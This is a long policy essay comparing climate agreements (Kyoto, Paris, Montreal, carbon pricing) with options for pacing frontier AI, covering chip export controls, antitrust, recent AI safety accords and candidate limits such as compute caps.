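In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack to prevent it, and a rushed project would be more likely to lose control of its AI. They conclude that the two powers face a problem of trust, which they can solve by cooperating. Their argument is strong for superintelligence but weak for the next few models, which could bring commercial and military advantages without a decisive breakthrough. A government could agree that building superintelligence would be disastrous and still want to build every model short of it.

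### Washington, Beijing and the chip supply

The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted to hand that decision to AI anyway, so the promise fits Barrett's account of agreements that are easy to reach because they change little.

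On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising some outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so neither country avoided a real constraint by staying out. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

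Access to advanced chips is the closest thing AI has to Nordhaus's tariff. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Few countries could supply replacements, because American companies design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. A country cut off from all these suppliers would find it much harder to train frontier models.

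But export controls do not yet work as a club's penalty, because a penalty brings outsiders in only if joining removes it. The United States uses the controls to hold back China's armed forces and AI industry, and China cannot end them by accepting limits on dangerous AI. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Washington was willing to trade access to chips, but it asked for money rather than limits on dangerous AI.

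Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so anyone who wants a slowdown without China has a reason to keep China short of chips. But getting China to join requires offering it chips, which it could use to catch up. A government could start with a small offer, such as chips for data centres that run existing models, and extend it as inspectors became more confident about how China used the chips.

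Chip controls also differ from tariffs because they reduce the exporter's sales, whereas economists calculate that a small tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it. The controls encourage the target to build its own chips, which weakens the penalty every year. The target can also retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

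The penalty would probably work better on other countries. A government that wants to host large data centres but has no chip industry could hardly refuse reasonable conditions, such as reporting large training runs. That would stop developers from moving to places without rules, much as Europe's border charge discourages factories from moving abroad.

### When companies agree among themselves

Companies that try to slow down together could be breaking the law even if no government objects to their aim. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

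American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The law is strict for good reason, since companies can agree to slow a technology at the public's expense. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog.

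The subscribers may still struggle to prove their case. Similar public statements by several executives are not in themselves an agreement, and companies have a protected right to campaign together for legislation. A joint decision to delay particular models would be much riskier legally.

The threat of antitrust action alone can be enough to end cooperation, as it was for a group of insurers that had promised to cut the emissions linked to their business to net zero. In May 2023, the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to the members suggesting that the group might violate antitrust law. Many of the largest insurers left within weeks, and the group closed in 2024, though no court had ruled against it.

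Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step because it could let companies share information about dangerous behaviour and testing methods while leaving launch dates and prices to competition. If the aim is to slow the whole industry, a law that sets the same limit for everyone is safer than any exemption, because companies would be following the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

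### Remedies that need only a few states

Some of these remedies could begin without a global treaty, and they differ in how many governments must take part.

| Remedy | Who has to take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust guidance, or a national limit on pace | The United States | Does not bind developers elsewhere |
| Joint restraint at the frontier | The United States and China | Each must be able to see that the other is complying |
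| Chips in exchange for accepting limits | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other suppliers | Retaliation, and chips made in China |
| Trade penalties on countries without AI rules | A few large markets, such as the EU and the United States | Retaliation, and resentment in poorer countries |
| Control of models that anyone can copy | Nearly every country with a capable developer | One refusal can defeat it |

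Barrett's theory offers the most hope for the case in the second row. Two countries that both gain from joint restraint can sustain it, because each can threaten to resume if the other does. The threat works only if a country can detect cheating in time and catch up afterwards, and it might be unable to do either in a fast-moving AI race. Shorter steps would make the threat more credible, since a government that risks falling a month behind can respond more easily than one that risks falling two years behind.

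Climate economists have also designed a way for a small group of countries to bring in others without asking them for equal effort. Iverson (2024) proposes a club with two tiers, in which outer members must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the inner members' price or face tariffs. The inner members have a reason to raise their price because doing so raises everyone else's too. In his model, an inner tier of only the United States and the EU achieves a third of the ideal cut in emissions, or four and a half times what countries would achieve separately.

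A similar arrangement for AI would place strict limits on the few countries that train frontier models and ask others only to refuse to host developers escaping those limits. Countries without a frontier company would give up very little, so free-riding would mostly be a problem among the few countries that have one. Iverson's inner tier leaves out China, but the inner tier for AI could not, because one unrestrained frontier developer could undo the others' restraint.

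## Choosing between binding targets, pledges and phase-out schedules

Governments that are willing to restrain themselves together must still choose what kind of commitment to make. Since 1987 they have tried three kinds to protect the atmosphere: binding targets under Kyoto, national pledges under Paris, and a schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals under Montreal. Only Montreal has come close to achieving its purpose, but it had the easiest task, so its design doesn't fully explain its better results.

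### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol limited how much greenhouse gas each of nearly 40 industrialised countries could emit between 2008 and 2012. Together, these targets amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no targets, because governments had agreed in the UNFCCC that rich countries should act first.

Kyoto lost its largest participant, the United States, over that exemption. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set no targets for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate, where ratification requires a two-thirds vote, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. *After Paris* (Perlo,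 2025) blames over-optimistic negotiators who failed to allow for what American politicians would ratify.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and Russia for 17 per cent, so without the United States, the others needed Russia to reach the threshold. Russia ratified the protocol in late 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

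Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But governments still had to negotiate the next period's targets, so a country in breach could hold out for an easy one. It could also withdraw without penalty. Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990 but was emitting nearly a fifth more. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, two weeks before the period ended. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of permits.

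In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen checked the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol throughout, and found that all had formally complied. Nine had emitted more than their targets and covered the excess with permits and credits from abroad. As a group, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed. Binding targets can be easy to meet, however, and much of that surplus came from the former Soviet bloc, where industry had collapsed before anyone signed the protocol.

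Economists disagree about whether Kyoto lowered emissions. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but they found no fall in the emissions caused by what its people consumed, because the country imported more carbon-heavy goods. Two later studies compared each country with a weighted average of similar countries without targets. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found hardly any effect on the main participants, while Nada Maamoun (2019) again found a reduction of about 7 per cent. The participants produced perhaps a fifth of the world's emissions, so even a 7 per cent cut would be less than 2 per cent of the global total. Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

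### Pledge and review in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement avoids most of Kyoto's quarrels through pledge and review, a system in which each party sets its own commitment and the group reviews progress without penalties. Every five years, each country must submit a new pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, which should be stronger than the last. It must also report on its progress every two years, but it has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged.

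American negotiators needed the Paris Agreement's emission targets to be non-binding, because a binding duty could have required Senate approval. On the last day of the conference, they noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The organisers changed the word to "should" and presented this as a technical correction. President Obama could then join without the Senate's approval, but his successors could also leave without it, and President Trump has now done so twice.

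The global stocktake takes place between rounds of pledges, and governments have about two years to reflect its result in their next pledges. The first stocktake ended at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 with a call to transition away from fossil fuels, the first any COP had agreed. The next pledges were due in February 2025, and about 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline.

Governments write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, so they have little reason to stay out and little reason to promise more than they already meant to do. As a result, nearly every country joined, but the commitments are weak. The designers hoped that review by other countries would raise ambition over time. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2016 by adding a review stage to a game like their earlier ones. It affected the targets and pledges that players announced but hardly changed what they paid. Harvard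 International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests one reason governments rarely press each other: criticising another country's failure may draw attention to their own.

### Montreal's phase-out schedule

The Montreal Protocol lists chemicals that damage the ozone layer and sets dates by which countries must cut production and use of each one. Governments soon brought the dates forward. The table gives the timetable for the main CFCs in richer countries.

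| Agreed in | Required cut | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 50% | 1998 |
| 1990 | 100% | 2000 |
| 1992 | 100% | 1996 |

A rule about adjustments made this speed possible. Once a chemical is on the list, two-thirds of the parties can vote to tighten its timetable, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. About six months later the change binds every party, even those that voted against it. In practice governments have settled adjustments by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Kyoto had no such rule for tightening targets, and its second set, for 2013 to 2020, took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

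The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join until governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Rich and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it, so neither group can control the money alone.

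The treaty banned members from trading the listed chemicals with countries outside it, or buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, unless the outside country could show that it was following the timetable. Each country that joined left producers outside with one fewer customer, so the pressure to join grew with the membership. Barrett sees this as the treaty's cleverest feature, because if the threat of a ban persuades nearly every country to join, the ban hardly ever has to be imposed. Taiwan, which could not join because it is not a UN member, followed the timetable to avoid the ban.

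The treaty also allows exemptions for uses that are essential and have no workable substitute. Makers of asthma inhalers went on using CFCs for years after refrigerator makers had stopped. American farmers won an exemption for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, that began in 2005 at more than a third of the country's earlier use. Governments had to renew it every year on expert advice, which kept it from becoming a permanent loophole, and by 2016 it had shrunk to about 1 per cent of that earlier use.

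That advice came from technical panels that included engineers from the industries using the chemicals. Electronics companies, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC. Their engineers found that they could clean with water instead, or solder in a way that needed no cleaning, and shared these methods with the other companies. The panels therefore gave governments a reliable idea of how fast each industry could change, and helped them all change faster.

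The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties and has ended about 99 per cent of the use of the chemicals it set out to eliminate, despite some illegal production in the 2010s. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs, which are among the chemicals the treaty phased out, also trap heat. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the treaty would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by five to six times as much as the Kyoto Protocol's first targets aimed to.

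### How much of Montreal's success was luck

Sceptics say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because CFC producers were few and substitutes were at hand, and they are right about the producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could afford to lose the business, which brought in only a few per cent of its revenue.

Chemists had a good idea of what might replace CFCs, but it took the prospect of a treaty to make developing substitutes worth the money. DuPont had cut back its search in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market or regulators gave it a reason.

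The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a stronger argument for luck in 2007, when he compared what each treaty offered the United States. The American government had estimated that Montreal would cost the country $21 billion and bring almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have paid off even if no other country had followed. For Kyoto, Sunstein used an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. No voting rule or trade ban could have made Kyoto attractive to a government that believed those figures.

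The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal system to HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. It helps to show how much of Montreal's success came from design rather than luck. Governments still agreed on dates, grace periods and money for poorer countries, even without the threat of skin cancer. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed a Kyoto-style treaty, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers, which had substitutes to sell, lobbied for it. Montreal's design can therefore work on a climate problem, but there is still no example of it working without substitutes.

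### The consensus rule and the collapse in Antalya

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote, but parties to the UNFCCC can vote only on a few matters, such as amendments to the convention. When the COP first met in 1995, governments could not agree on a voting rule, and they have worked without one since. A decision passes only if no country formally objects, though the chair has some discretion. In 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún conference declared a consensus over Bolivia's protest, but a chair can do this only when the objecting country has few allies.

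At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an overall political declaration, the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the last draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that the world was expected to exceed it. The draft also included a goal of raising electricity's share of energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. It did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels by name, and only recalled the Dubai decision that contained those words. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) recounts that Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, later said the EU had insisted on the wording while Saudi Arabia told him "these words must be out".

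The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without the pact. The EU, Britain and several countries highly exposed to warming had rejected it. Governments adopted many smaller decisions, and around 80 countries signed up to the electricity target outside the formal talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

People usually blame the consensus rule for letting oil exporters block progress. In Antalya, it also let countries block a declaration they thought was too weak. The Marshall Islands and Vanuatu preferred no declaration to one that promoted carbon capture and accepted overshooting the temperature limit without a credible plan to bring temperatures back down.

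Before the Antalya meeting, Panama announced that it would object to any outcome that did not open a path to majority voting, according to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed allowing votes as a last resort, and delegates set the proposal aside again on the first day in Antalya. They also failed to agree on a separate item about how the UNFCCC makes decisions, so under the draft rules it moves to next year's agenda. Majority voting is very hard to adopt in a body that, like the UNFCCC, needs consensus to change its rules.

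Voting might not have given the reformers what they wanted. Chatterjee and Kung, who blame the EU for the collapse, report that the EU claimed 130 countries supported a fossil fuel roadmap, but that blocs with more than 100 members did not back it. If they are right, a simple majority might have passed the pact as it stood. Voting makes it easier for treaty members to reach a decision, but does not guarantee stronger commitments, and the outvoted side may include the countries whose emissions matter most.

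### The agreements AI already has

Governments and companies have made several agreements about frontier AI, most of them since 2023. The main ones all resemble the Paris Agreement more than the Kyoto or Montreal Protocols, and most lack even the Paris Agreement's system of review.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below that level. This promise comes closer to pacing than any later agreement. But each company chose its own threshold and judges whether its own models have crossed it, and several missed the deadline for publishing one. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025,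 focused on the benefits of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India held another in New Delhi a year later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI in general.) He signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should put in place:

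1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and how well it follows its developers' intentions, during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The outside auditor is an improvement on a bare promise, and nobody has comparable access to a government's files under the Paris Agreement. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord sets no limit on what a company may build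 or how fast.

Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call of 9 November within a day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including these three, and nine companies, with Sakana AI missing. The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their findings in a standard format. Developers commit to being able to shut a model down, even during training. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decide when to allow it. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, but the version in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

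The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks a means of enforcement. It does, but any stricter agreement would benefit from a common evaluation method, because governments cannot enforce a limit if each measures it differently.

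At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, under independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's declaration asked for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. China and India made a similar demand before they joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries without a frontier AI company will want something in return for accepting rules about technology developed elsewhere.

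| Agreement | Who takes part | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Only at a threshold each company sets itself |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six American companies | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November | None |
| Guterres's framework, proposed in 2026 | All UN members | None proposed so far |

A year is very little time for more than 190 governments to negotiate an agreement. The UNFCCC took about fifteen months, and its drafters finished that quickly by leaving out binding targets. Guterres could well get a similar framework by late 2027, with general duties and a yearly meeting. After the UNFCCC, climate negotiators needed more than five years to add binding numerical targets, and the largest emitter rejected them.

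### What an AI Paris Agreement would do

Some writers propose modelling AI governance on the Paris Agreement. Harvard International Review acknowledges that states can promise little under that agreement, but argues that a broad AI treaty would at least show that rivals can still cooperate. The closest to such a treaty so far is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy. It is legally binding, but critics object to its exceptions for private companies and military uses, which exclude much of what pacing is meant to address.

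AI pledges would also be hard to review, because AI has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. If one government promised to test models before release, another to delay large training runs and a third to fund safety research, reviewers could check whether each kept its promise, but not how far the promises together fell short of what was needed.

The five-year cycle is also too slow for AI. If governments had made their first AI pledges when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the second round would not be due until November 2027. Governments could meet every six months instead, but more frequent reviews do not strengthen a pledge that a government deliberately made weak.

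Perlo criticises the AI summits for drifting towards the same weaknesses as the COPs. The COPs took 21 years to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central promises are not binding, and the 2025 AI summit's declaration was weaker still. Like Chatham House, he wants governments to have a text ready before the risks become concrete, and he also wants it to be enforceable. Drafting early is sound advice, but that doesn't mean the text should be binding in the way Kyoto was, since the most important countries stayed out of Kyoto or left it. Enforceable terms help only if those countries would lose something by refusing them.

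The number of parties that must comply matters more than whether their commitments are formally binding. A climate treaty still does some good if its members make only weak efforts, but 190 weak AI pledges achieve almost nothing if the country leading the race pledges nothing. Pledge and review is therefore a poor way to limit frontier development, but a reasonable way to spread testing standards, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are useful in any country that adopts them.

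### A schedule for a few, pledges for the rest

For countries that can train frontier models, a schedule like the Montreal Protocol's is the best of the three designs. It would list particular activities and the conditions a developer must meet before going further, such as passing agreed tests before AI systems may do AI research without close human supervision. Members could tighten a condition by adjustment within months and exempt some medical research, as the protocol exempted inhalers. One large reservation is that members would also need to relax conditions as safety research succeeds, which the protocol's members never had to do because they had no wish to bring CFCs back.

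A phase-out schedule can make mutual restraint easier to agree on and revise once governments want it, but it won't make them want it. Cheap substitutes made governments want to phase out older refrigerants, whereas AI developers would be giving up speed, which has no substitute.

A treaty on pacing AI has to include the United States and China from the start. Kyoto set a binding target for the United States but not for China, and the United States refused to ratify it. The protocol was to take effect once countries producing a set share of the relevant emissions had ratified. The United States produced 36 per cent of those emissions, so any threshold above 64 per cent would have kept the protocol from taking effect without it. Such a rule would suit an AI treaty, because each side fears holding back while the other races, though it would have been a bad rule for Kyoto, where the other countries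 could still do some good alone. If an AI treaty took effect only when both countries had ratified, neither would have to go first.

A few other countries would need to join early, including Britain, France and the main chip suppliers. Montreal began with about two dozen signatories and grew to include every country, helped by its trade ban. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but could hardly join a treaty with China. Its conduct under Montreal suggests that it could follow the rules from outside and keep its access to members' markets.

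Voting would matter less in an AI agreement than it does in the Montreal Protocol. The agreement would have only two decisive members. Neither would accept being outvoted, and either could end the agreement by leaving. They would do better to agree in advance which test results trigger a tighter condition, so that they don't have to renegotiate during an emergency. Votes become useful later, when a larger membership has to settle technical details and no single objector should be able to block a decision.

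American ratification is the hardest obstacle to design around. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, while the next president can abandon an agreement made on presidential authority alone, as happened with the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment because American companies stood to gain from it. Six large AI companies have already accepted outside audits under the White House Accord, so they might support a treaty that held Chinese competitors to the same standard. The Trump administration opposes a slowdown, so for now governments can make more progress on the evaluation methods promised in the Paris Call, which they would need before they could apply a schedule.

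## Choosing what to limit and checking compliance

A phase-out schedule works only if governments can set a numerical limit for each party and check whether the party exceeded it. Climate negotiators set and check limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. People who want to pace AI have no such unit, and many of their disagreements are about what to measure instead.

### How a tonne became a common unit

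Even the climate unit is partly a convention. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but less than 30 times as much over 100 years, because methane breaks down much sooner. Governments chose the 100-year figure. Using the 20-year figure would make methane from cattle and leaking gas pipes count almost three times as much relative to carbon dioxide from coal plants. The unit works because every country uses the same one and because it has a physical link to warming whichever period they choose.

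AI companies could agree on a convention too. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability called perplexity. Perplexity generally measures how well a model predicts unseen text. It could be used to rank models, which might be enough for a rule that applies only to the strongest ones, but AI would still lack a unit for measuring danger.

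Once governments can count emissions, they can restrict them in two main ways. A carbon tax charges a fixed price per tonne and lets emitters decide how much to emit. A permit system fixes the quantity instead. The government issues a limited number of permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and companies trade them. A company that can cut cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, so the cuts happen where they cost least. To stay within a carbon budget, a government can issue fewer permits each year so that the total ever issued equals the budget.

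### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

If governments knew exactly what emissions cuts would cost, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when they don't know, the better choice depends on how fast the cost of cutting another tonne rises compared with how fast the benefit falls.

Suppose a government wants factories to cut their emissions. The first tonne cut is worth €100 to society, and the value falls by €1 with each further million tonnes. The first tonne costs nothing to cut, and the cost rises by €4 with each further million tonnes. The best cut is 20 million tonnes, because at that point another tonne costs €80 to cut and is worth €80. The government can order that cut, or set a tax of €80 per tonne and expect the same result.

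But if cutting each tonne turns out to cost €20 more than expected, the best cut becomes 16 million tonnes. The tax produces a cut of 15 million, because factories stop cutting when another tonne would cost them more than €80. The order still forces them to cut 20 million.

With the two slopes exchanged, the value falls by €4 and the cost rises by €1 with each million tonnes. The planned cut is still 20 million tonnes, but the matching tax is only €20. If costs turn out €20 higher, the factories pay the tax and cut nothing.

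| | Best cut | Cut under the tax | Cut under the order | Loss from the tax | Loss from the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit falls slowly, cost rises fast | 16 million tonnes | 15 million | 20 million | €2.5 million | €40 million |
| Benefit falls fast, cost rises slowly | 16 million tonnes | 0 | 20 million | €640 million | €40 million |

Weitzman's rule gives the difference between the two losses directly:

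advantage of a tax = uncertainty × (slope of cost − slope of benefit) ÷ (2 × slope of cost²)

Uncertainty here means the variance of the cost, which is 20² = 400 in the example. A tax is better when the cost slope is steeper than the benefit slope, and a cap is better when the benefit slope is steeper, as it would be near a threshold where harm suddenly grows.

Carbon dioxide does its damage by accumulating, so one year's emissions barely change the harm that the next tonne does. This favours a tax over a cap, and Richard Newell and William Pizer calculated in 2003 that a tax would bring several times the net benefit. The European Commission proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and the proposal failed. Europe adopted emissions permits instead, which needed only a qualified majority.

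### What Europe's permit market achieved

The EU opened its carbon market for power stations and heavy industry in 2005. Governments handed out the first permits based largely on companies' own estimates of their emissions, which no one had properly checked. In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed that there were more permits than emissions, and the price more than halved within weeks. By the end of 2007 a permit cost a few cents, because companies could not carry it over into the next period.

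A second surplus followed when the financial crisis cut industrial output and companies bought cheap credits from abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2 billion permits, more than a year's emissions from the whole market, and a permit's price was below €5. The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. Since 2019 a reserve has automatically withdrawn permits whenever the surplus passes a set size, and since 2023 the EU has cancelled most of what the reserve holds. The permit price reached about €100 in early 2023.

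Christoph writes in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, that the emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Subsidies for wind and solar power, cheaper gas and the recession caused part of that fall. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market lowered the EU's total emissions by 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016, although permits were cheap for most of that time.

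In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes around the world. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5 and 21 per cent, or by 4 to 15 per cent after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Jessica Green's 2021 review found average cuts of at most 2 per cent a year, which can add up to the totals in the later review. Carbon pricing has therefore reduced emissions, but only modestly at the prices governments have been willing to charge.

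An AI regulator could most easily repeat Europe's first mistake, which was to set a cap before governments had reliable figures. Companies that expected a cap had an incentive to overestimate their emissions. A regulator that plans to limit compute should collect audited figures for about a year before it sets a number. The reserve is worth copying because it tightens the market by a formula that governments agreed in advance, without a new negotiation each time.

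### When companies earn money from a baseline

The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones through the Clean Development Mechanism. A project earned one credit for each tonne its emissions fell below a baseline, the amount it would have emitted without the payment. Nobody can observe a baseline, and both the seller and the buyer of a credit gain if it is set too high.

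The worst case involved HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, while the credits for doing so would be worth about €4.7 billion. A factory could earn almost twice as much from those credits as from selling the refrigerant.

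The scheme's designers had seen the danger, so they admitted only older factories and limited how much waste gas per tonne of refrigerant could earn credits. But in 2011 Lambert Schneider found that some factories made more of the gas when they could earn credits for it and less when they couldn't. In 2015 he and Anja Kollmuss reported the same pattern under a sister scheme in Russia, where factories produced more waste gas than ever before once they could sell credits for destroying the extra. The EU stopped accepting credits for HFC-23 in 2013. Three years later, a study for the European Commission concluded that 85 per cent of the projects it examined were unlikely to have delivered real, additional cuts.

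AI companies already describe their restraint relative to a baseline. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right, but only Anthropic knows what its schedule was, and schedules slip for many reasons. If a government rewarded companies for delays, they would have a reason to plan earlier dates. A rule should therefore limit something that an outsider can observe, such as how long a finished model has waited, and give no credit for plans a company has dropped.

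### Four things a regulator could limit in AI

The main candidates are compute, measured capability, the time between model generations, and release to the public.

| What to limit | What a regulator would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, electricity and records of use | The same compute produces stronger models every year |
| Measured capability | Results of agreed tests | Tests can miss the dangers that matter most |
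| Time between generations | When a company finishes a model and when it starts using it for research | Someone must decide which models count as new |
| Release | What a company offers to customers | Does not cover harm during testing and internal use |

Limits on release mainly help prevent misuse by customers. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.

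Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts proposals into three groups, which are input limits (such as compute caps), safety gates that a company must pass before going further, and speed limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. He thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow AI down just to give legislators and cybersecurity teams time to react, without telling companies how to make it safe. Leicht expects politicians to want a slowdown soon, whether or not China agrees to one. If nobody has designed a good method by then, he expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory.

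*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies something close to Weitzman's rule. It proposes a hard cap on the compute companies use for research and development, to guard against risks that could arise suddenly, such as losing control of a model. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their compute use, to address harms that grow gradually enough for society to adapt.

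Weitzman's analysis fits this case well but not completely. If experts knew where the sudden danger began, the benefit of restraint would rise steeply there and a cap would clearly be better. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, the benefit rises more gradually, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. A cap still has an advantage because no regulator knows how much tax a company would pay to stay ahead, and in the second row of the example a mistake about costs made the tax useless.

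### Why a fixed compute cap loosens with time

Compute is the easiest of the four to count. Christoph points out that companies already meter, log and bill it, and that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. But the same amount of compute will train a much better model in 2028 than in 2026, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet just as much in either year.

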